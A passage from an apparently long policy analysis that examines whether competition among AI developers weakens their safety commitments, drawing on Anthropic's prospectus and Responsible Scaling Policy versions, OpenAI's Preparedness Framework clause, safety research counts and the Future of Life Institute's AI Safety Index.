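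Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the last three better. He also listed steps Anthropic had taken in the past year that he said helped safety and hurt the company commercially. These included delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions very strictly, supporting California's AI transparency law (SB 53) and limits on chip exports, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

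Of these, the Mythos delay and the biological filters are the clearest evidence of safety investment, because Anthropic turned away customers to prevent harm. Its quarrel with the Department of War was also expensive. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic made that sacrifice for a principle about how people use AI, and it is little evidence of whether the company tests its models properly. Supporting SB 53 took some political courage, but the law also binds Anthropic's competitors, so it reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. The gift of stock is generous but does not by itself make any model safer.

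Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had substantial downsides. But he thought other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

The two lists partly measure different things. Amodei's examples are about how much Anthropic gives up for safety, while Calvin's first four are about how fast the rest of the company is growing. Both men can be right if Anthropic sacrifices more revenue every year while safety becomes a smaller part of what it does.

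The remark about second place is the most relevant to competition, because it is almost the laggard claim in Anthropic's own words. The company's history does not support it very well, since Anthropic withheld the first Claude and introduced its Level 3 safeguards while it was behind. Amodei (2026) has since taken a milder position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) was less flattering in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluding that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both.

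### What the prospectus discloses

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. A company selling shares must warn investors about major risks to its profits, so the document is a good source on what safety might cost Anthropic.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a team studies whether each model could help attackers before it is released, and that the company may then delay the model, restrict it or keep it from general use.

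Sharma describes a procedure that has no budget, and suggests that boards ask their finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue. Huxiu puts Anthropic's computing commitments at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, or $53–66 billion a year if spread evenly, which is about as much as its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. These commitments put pressure on the company to keep selling new models even if no rival is close. They also tie it to a competitor, Google, which is one of its largest suppliers of computing power. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that the company does not disclose how much it pays each of them.

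In a separate analysis published in September, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%. If research took half of all Anthropic's computing power, safety research would come to 3% of the total. The estimate covers a single week, probably before most of the summer's staff transfers, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. It therefore can't show whether safety's share rose or fell as Anthropic moved from third place to first.

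Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. By his account, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but wanted any slower pace to apply to the whole industry, and it warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. In June, the company had similarly suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if Anthropic's global peers agreed.

Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run. The delay is compatible with the prospectus if the company will accept a short delay alone but a long one only if its rivals delay too, and the waiting periods fit that reading. Amodei thinks a law should make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much caution the company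 gives up because its rivals are not bound by the same rule. It may overstate the effect, since a company testing a new practice would sensibly start small even if it had no rivals.

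## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic and OpenAI have put in writing how a rival's conduct could change their safeguards. These competitor clauses are unusually direct evidence, because outsiders can read what a company expects to do instead of guessing its motive from the date of a layoff or a launch. But the clauses describe hypothetical cases, and the companies knew that regulators, customers and rivals would read them.

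### How Anthropic's exception grew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The company committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

The policy had a very narrow exception for rivals, which would not have covered losing customers to OpenAI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, quotes the exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

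A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary careless competitor, passed or was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It added that if it lowered them, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. They include security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now starts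 from weaker ones that it will strengthen only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

| Version | How rivals mattered | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Could loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency | Behind OpenAI |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Could lower safeguards if a rival neglected its own | Behind OpenAI |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Stricter future safeguards depend on rivals or on a clear lead | Behind OpenAI in capability, about to pass it in revenue |
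| 3.4, July 2026 | Same scheme, with a redefined threshold | First in both |

Anthropic made its safety promises more dependent on what rivals did while its own competitive position was improving. If falling behind had caused the change, it should have come when Anthropic's position was worsening. A likelier cause is that Anthropic would soon have to keep the promises. In 2023 the strictest safeguards applied only to models that nobody could yet build, so promising them required almost nothing of the company. By 2026 its models were approaching the thresholds at which those safeguards would apply.

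Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would also have failed that standard, but it could have stopped and waited until the standard became achievable. Anthropic thinks it can't do that. Competition therefore explains Anthropic's unwillingness to wait better than it explains the difficulty of the safeguards.

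In the policy, Anthropic argues against waiting because, if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic rewrote the policy in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, denied that the earlier versions had been unconditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, though he grants that readers could easily get a different impression. Williams and Freund agree about the wording but blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

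### What Appendix A commits Anthropic to

The commitments that depend on rivals are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The third row of the table, which is not in the appendix, covers the case that the other rows leave out.

| If | Then Anthropic will | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
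| Strong evidence shows that *all* competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| At least one of those competitors can't make the argument, or the evidence is missing | Decide case by case, and "strongly consider" pausing | **No** |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

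The promise in the first row closely matches the shrinking-lead claim, because the duty to delay ends when the lead does. This duty will seldom apply, since leads have been short since GPT-4 and Anthropic can rarely have clear evidence about what its rivals are training. The company acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its best judgment.

Because the second row uses the word "all", one careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if four others are as careful as Anthropic could wish. This is what the new-entrant claim predicts, that one careless newcomer makes an established company do less.

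Mowshowitz read the scheme as promising safety "then and only then" when Anthropic leads (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). That is too harsh, since under the second row the policy can require a delay even when Anthropic doesn't lead. Anthropic also promises to maintain its Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But Mowshowitz is right that no rule in the policy would stop a release in the third case.

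Anthropic does promise to be open in that case. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly because rivals pose the risk anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs, how far the comparison influenced its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make a risky release more embarrassing and would give outsiders an unusually clear record of competition affecting a decision.

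The last row is the only one in which a rival's conduct can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards without also giving it a reason to hold back. It fits the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies usually then become much more interested in the practice. The promise to match rivals puts the same pressure on Anthropic. However, Anthropic itself judges whether a safeguard would burden it more than it burdened the rival.

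### When a model is "highly capable"

The first two rows apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic's threshold for these is very high. Models meet it if they replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to speed up further.

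Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Because yearly gains multiply, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one (2 × 9).

Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of a runaway acceleration. The clarification is reasonable, but it also delays when Appendix A applies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, because he expects companies to modify a threshold once a model crosses it and seems harmless.

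Anthropic has since announced, in a November 10 amendment to its share prospectus, that it reached this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR had already concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models might plausibly have crossed it. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been reached by then.

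It is unclear whether this brought Appendix A into force. The first row can apply when a highly capable model is imminent, but the filing gives no date for one. That row also requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 a week later. The second or third row therefore seems more likely to apply, depending on how good OpenAI's safeguards are. Anthropic does not appear to have given its view on this in public.

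### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported on its hurried testing. The clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It applies if another developer releases or develops a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that type of risk, on four conditions:

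1. It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's policy allows this only if the rival also neglected its safeguards. According to the article, OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

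OpenAI published the clause about three weeks after losing first place to Google, but this timing is weak support for the shrinking-lead claim because such a framework probably takes longer than that to write. The clause also does not depend on OpenAI's rank, so OpenAI could use it while comfortably ahead if a careless developer far behind it crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's reasoning also differs from that of Anthropic, which fears losing influence if it waits. OpenAI argues, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019, that its safeguards protect fewer people once a criminal can use someone else's model. That argument holds whether or not a developer wants to win, so the clause is weaker evidence of racing than Appendix A is.

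The second condition is less strict than it looks if several companies adopt it. Suppose an unguarded model creates a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and each of five other developers would add 0.1 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own contribution negligible, but together they would raise the risk to 2.5%. The fourth condition does not prevent this, because it only requires each company to be more careful than the least careful one.

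Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it has to announce a weaker standard only when it uses the clause. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to judge ordinary safeguards sufficient without OpenAI having to announce a weaker standard.

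New laws may limit how much the clause can do. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. In it, OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and that rule has no exception for what rivals do. However, OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

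### Google DeepMind and Meta

The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is less specific. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that they, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger limit. "Some" of the four had cited conditions that depend on competitors, but the summary of the findings does not specify which companies. The institute separately urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses but made no such recommendation to Meta. This evidence therefore does not show that Google DeepMind or Meta has a clause like OpenAI's.

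If all four companies weakened their pledges, competitive position is a poor explanation, because Meta trailed throughout while the others took turns leading. A shared cause fits better. It could be competition among all four, the approach of thresholds that are expensive to meet, or the declining political interest in safety that Anthropic mentioned.

The companies' more recent support for slowing down is also conditional. According to the institute, in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but none offered to go first. Their support depended on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

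### Has any company invoked a clause?

No company appears to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so, and it responded to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026 by tightening its security. Williams and Freund treated Anthropic's use of its old exception as hypothetical, and Anthropic repeated in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not arisen.

This is only slightly reassuring, because a company that wants to do less can rewrite its policy instead. To invoke a clause, it has to admit that a safeguard is now weaker because of a competitor, but if it revises the policy, it can present the same change as an improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic each call their own framework a "living document". On May 14, 2025, the month it first applied its Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that Level 3 security must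 stop. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mainly from other sources, and did not mention competitors.

### GovAI's researchers on the new policy

In a commentary that gives their own views, not GovAI's, Williams and Freund say they disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They worry most that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking the promise would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was real. A report that finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports that partly make up for them.

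On the other hand, they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also think the old policy gave the company a bad incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Keeping the promise and then using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

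This conclusion depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. If the chance was one in ten, dropping the promise removed about a tenth of the caution its wording suggested. Williams and Freund may have been too pessimistic, since Anthropic did pause the general release of new models in November 2026 and delay a training run without any such promise. But a delay of some weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the old policy implied.

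They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would not depend on what rivals did, and outsiders could check it much more easily than a strong argument that risk is contained.

### Excuse, bargain or forecast

Appendix A may be an honest forecast that Anthropic's managers would not hold back for long if a careless rival were about to overtake them. If so, it is strong evidence for the shrinking-lead claim, because few people know better than the managers what the company would do. But people predict their own behavior badly in situations they have never faced. Anthropic's delays in November were more cautious than Appendix A clearly required, and Amodei presented them as first steps toward a law he wanted, not as an application of the policy.

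A policy that depends on what competitors do can also be an offer to them. Promising to match careful rivals gives them some reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise of restraint does not. Anthropic writes that such commitments may help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom", and OpenAI gives the same purpose for keeping its safeguards above a careless rival's. If the clauses are partly bargaining positions, the companies have reason to sound less willing to act alone than they are, and the clauses exaggerate how much competition would reduce safety.

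The clause can instead be an excuse prepared in advance. A company that wants to release a profitable model can point to a reckless competitor, and outsiders will struggle to check what that competitor has built or how well it is protected. The real cause would then be the wish for revenue, and the company might have released the model even without a rival. This excuse is harder to use under OpenAI's conditions than under Anthropic's third case, because OpenAI must confirm the facts and share evidence about its own safeguards.

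It's unclear from the wording alone which of these motives matters most, but an actual case might make it clearer, and one could come soon. Chinese developers often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards. If these models stay about seven months behind the American frontier, one with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would appear around the end of the year. It could take somewhat longer, because Mythos was ahead of the trend. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to keep safeguards that a determined attacker could avoid by using another model.

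## Safety research, staffing and ratings compared across companies

Testing the laggard claim, that trailing companies do less on safety than leading ones, requires comparing several companies at the same time. The best comparison would use the staff, money and computing power each company gives to safety, but companies keep almost all of these figures private, so outsiders have counted published research and graded companies' documents and conduct instead. By these measures, the three companies that have led on capability since 2023 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) do more on safety than all the others. But Anthropic, which usually ranks first of the three on safety, was behind OpenAI in capability for most of that time.

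### Figures that companies keep private

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine AI companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five returned the questionnaire, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, gave a number. It reported "10+" people, who work on the safety of current products, for example by preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no headcounts.

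No company publishes a yearly count of its safety staff, its safety budget, the hours testers spend on each model, the revenue it loses by delaying a model, or the share of its computing power that goes to safety over time. Anthropic's estimate of that share, 6%, covers a single week, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its 20% pledge it has delivered. Information about the size of safety teams at OpenAI and Meta comes mostly from former employees and unnamed insiders and is at least two years old.

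Companies are more open about what they give away. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's fund for independent alignment research, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5–15 million a year to outside safety researchers. These gifts are useful, but they are tiny compared with the billions that frontier developers spend on computing. They also don't slow the donor's releases, so they are weak evidence of what a company will sacrifice under pressure.

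Epoch AI could help fill the gap, because it estimates companies' total staff and keeps an archive of their job postings. Someone could calculate the share of each company's openings that were for safety work each month, then check whether it fell after a rival's launch. This would treat every company the same way and would not rely on anyone's memory. However, a posting may not lead to a hire, and one posting can fill several positions. A company that loses half its safety team will also advertise for replacements, so departures could look like an expansion.

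### Finke's count of research posts

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure safety's share of research. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, dating back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, dating back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Items with a safety probability above 50% counted as safety research. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety items over time.

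Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that OpenAI deserves more credit than it gets and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023. Taken at face value, these trends are the opposite of what the shrinking-lead claim predicts, because Anthropic was catching up in these years while OpenAI was losing its lead.

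But the count has serious problems, and the worst for Anthropic is that it left out the company's separate alignment site. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only there, including the results of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI and "Putting up Bumpers", a proposal for catching misaligned models. If Anthropic published a growing share of its safety work there, safety's share of the main blog would have fallen even if the research had not changed. OpenAI opened its own alignment blog in December 2025, so repeating the count the same way could show a false decline for OpenAI too.

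The other major problem is that companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 100 capability projects a year, and publishes all the safety projects but only 20 of the capability projects. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a sixth of its research. If competition then makes the company more secretive and it publishes only ten capability projects, safety's share of its publications rises to two-thirds, even though the company has done no more safety work. OpenAI has become much more secretive since 2019, which might explain part of its improvement on this measure.

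The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so if the language model misjudged one title, that year's share would change by about 17 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. DeepMind's figures are hard to compare with the others, as Finke acknowledges, because a list of papers includes much work that would never reach the front page of a company's website. DeepMind also publishes much more science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

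### Papers on extreme risks

A count of safety papers measures the amount of safety research, not its share, so unpublished capability research doesn't distort it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the rating site AI Lab Watch, listed companies' publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. His list ran to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added more companies.

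| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's safety research output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but Finke found that the company's safety share fell over the same period. Both can be true if the rest of the company grew faster.

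OpenAI published two of these papers in 2023, when it had its longest lead, and 12 in 2024, when it lost that lead. This doesn't fit the shrinking-lead claim. But research takes time, and OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in mid-2023, so some of the 2024 papers probably came from investment it made while it was comfortably ahead.

Meta published fewer papers when it was further behind, as the claim predicts. It published five in 2024, when Llama 3.1 came close to first place, and one in 2025, when Llama 4 was about ten months behind. In the first five months of 2026, as it was catching up again, it published three. But with so few papers, a couple of researchers changing jobs could produce the same pattern.

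Paper counts are also a flawed measure, because a minor experiment counts as much as a major discovery. Google DeepMind's count fell from 13 papers to nine while the company was restricting publication, so we can't tell how much its research declined, if at all.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weight for any indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. A score of 4.0 is an A, 3.0 a B, 2.0 a C and 1.0 a D.

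The December 2024 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The July 2025 grades come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI lead new AI safety index*, which gave letter grades but no scores.

| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
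| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, and the text of the Future of Life Institute's report still lists it as a C+. One expert marking a company down by a full letter in one area would lower its overall score by 0.024 if all seven experts graded that area. The panel and the indicators have also changed. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) used 34 indicators, and the index used 37 a year later. Two of the eight experts who graded the December 2025 edition did not grade the next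 one. Z.ai went from a D to an F and back to a D within about a year, with almost the same score at the start and the end. These changes probably reflect shifts in the graders' standards more than changes at Z.ai.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July 2026 edition as a sign that the voluntary safety system was starting to erode. The leading developers had weakened their promises to pause, but the scores of the top three companies fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the period when it dropped its implied promise to pause. One expert thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but the experts also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. A company can therefore promise less and still get a better grade by explaining itself more fully.

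### Disclosure or effort?

The index measures disclosure more than effort. The institute admits it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, because companies decide what to disclose and it cannot check their claims. For example, the institute can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. One of the six areas, information sharing, consists almost entirely of what companies publish, sign or say in public, and one of its indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. The grades for safety frameworks depend on written policies. The grades for risk assessment reflect effort more closely, but the experts can give credit only for tests they know about.

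Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work after its own staff had begun using the model widely, and the institute recommended that it examine the risks of internal use earlier. A company that did the same without disclosing it would avoid that criticism.

The experts depend least on companies' cooperation when they grade current harms, since outsiders can run many of the safety benchmarks themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B- in this area, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, although their overall scores were more than a full letter below Google DeepMind's. Much of the overall gap between the leaders and these two Chinese companies may therefore reflect differences in what they publish. But the benchmarks test fairly ordinary failures, so they are a poor guide to work on catastrophic risks.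 This area also includes lawsuits and accidents, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have more of those than one with few users.

The top four companies stay in the same order if we leave out information sharing and average the other five grades, so their ranking doesn't just reflect how much they disclose in that area. The influence of reputation is harder to rule out, because the experts know which company they are grading. The index is similar to the ranking that, according to Finke, people in AI safety generally give: Anthropic first, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies last.

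Two other ratings, from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, are not fully independent of the index. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' written safety frameworks. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that area of the index, but its own experts decide the grades. In July 2026 those experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of papers as evidence. If all three ratings put Anthropic first, their agreement partly reflects shared evidence.

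### xAI and DeepSeek

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for safety. That same month, xAI came within a point of first place on Epoch AI's capability index. Meta also got a D, with a model about ten months behind the best. The institute later advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4, its main model that summer. xAI's safety record was already poor when it was further behind, so there is no sign that it became more or less careful as it caught up.

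In 2026 xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no results on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI does have a safety framework with numerical thresholds for a few risks, which is more than some leading companies offer, but the experts found no procedure linking those thresholds to release decisions. They also criticized xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" real people.

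Part of the drop may be due to disclosure, though, and neither xAI's nor Meta's new rank is good evidence of a change in safety effort. xAI did not answer the questionnaire in 2026, for the first time since the index began. Its grades for information sharing and governance each fell by a full letter, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of its overall decline. Meta answered in 2026 after not responding for the previous edition. Its largest gain was in information sharing, while its grade for current harms fell.

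DeepSeek has no published safety framework, no papers on Stein-Perlman's extended list and no public plan for monitoring its own use of its models. The institute gave it an F in July 2025, six months after R1 came within three points of the best model. Meta, which was further behind with Llama 4, got a D. DeepSeek has signed Chinese safety commitments, but the institute thinks DeepSeek's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative. By April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard the institute uses to select companies.

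These newcomers lower the industry's average, but the index shows little sign that they made established companies do less. The six companies in the first edition, which already included xAI, averaged 1.25 in December 2024 and 1.63 in July 2026. The average for all nine companies in the 2026 edition was 1.27, because DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had joined with low scores. The overall average therefore barely changed, even though the original six had improved, at least on paper.

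### Does the safety ranking follow the capability ranking?

OpenAI led Epoch AI's capability index around the time of each of the four editions, but Anthropic ranked first for safety every time. OpenAI ranked third for safety in 2024 and second after that. If leading made a company the most careful, OpenAI should have ranked first for safety at least once. The 2026 result is less clear, because Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview that spring and may already have been ahead. Anthropic took first place on the capability index on June 9, 2026, six days after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition.

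The laggard claim has more support when we compare the three leaders with everyone else. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the only companies to have led on capability since 2023, and they took the top three places for safety in all four editions. If safety were unrelated to capability, the three most capable of nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of also ranking as the three safest, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the four editions mostly grade the same companies on the same practices, so they don't count as four independent confirmations.

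Even if the correlation isn't due to luck, it could have a cause other than competition. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded by people who expected AI to become extremely powerful and worried about the consequences. Those views are a reason both to start building advanced AI early and to hire safety researchers, so they could produce both rankings even if being ahead never made any company more careful. The leaders also have more money than companies such as Mistral, and they face different laws and public expectations from the Chinese developers. We can't hold all of this constant with only nine companies, none of which combines, for example, Anthropic's founders with Meta's competitive position.

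According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers of the first edition thought that companies without independent oversight had been unable to resist "profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety". They may be right, but this is a judgment about motives, which grades cannot measure. It also applies as much to a company that is well ahead as to one that is behind.

Following one company over time is more useful, since its founders and history stay largely the same. OpenAI's score rose from 1.32 in December 2024 to 2.31 a year later, the largest increase of any company, while its lead in capability shrank from about six months to at most three. This seems to contradict the shrinking-lead claim, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was rushing its tests. If the newspaper's sources were right, some of OpenAI's testing got worse while its score improved.

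## Competition and safety in other industries

Nine AI companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but other fields have thousands of firms or projects. Outsiders can also measure outcomes in those fields, such as accidents, deaths and failed inspections. Researchers can compare people who are racing with people who do the same work without racing, or see what happens when a government changes the rules. Their results don't measure how much competition has affected AI companies, but they show that competition can make work more or less careful, depending on the conditions.

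### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. They measured how promising each project was by predicting, from facts known before it began, how often other scientists would cite the result. Teams on the most promising projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than those on the least promising. They also finished more than two months sooner, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

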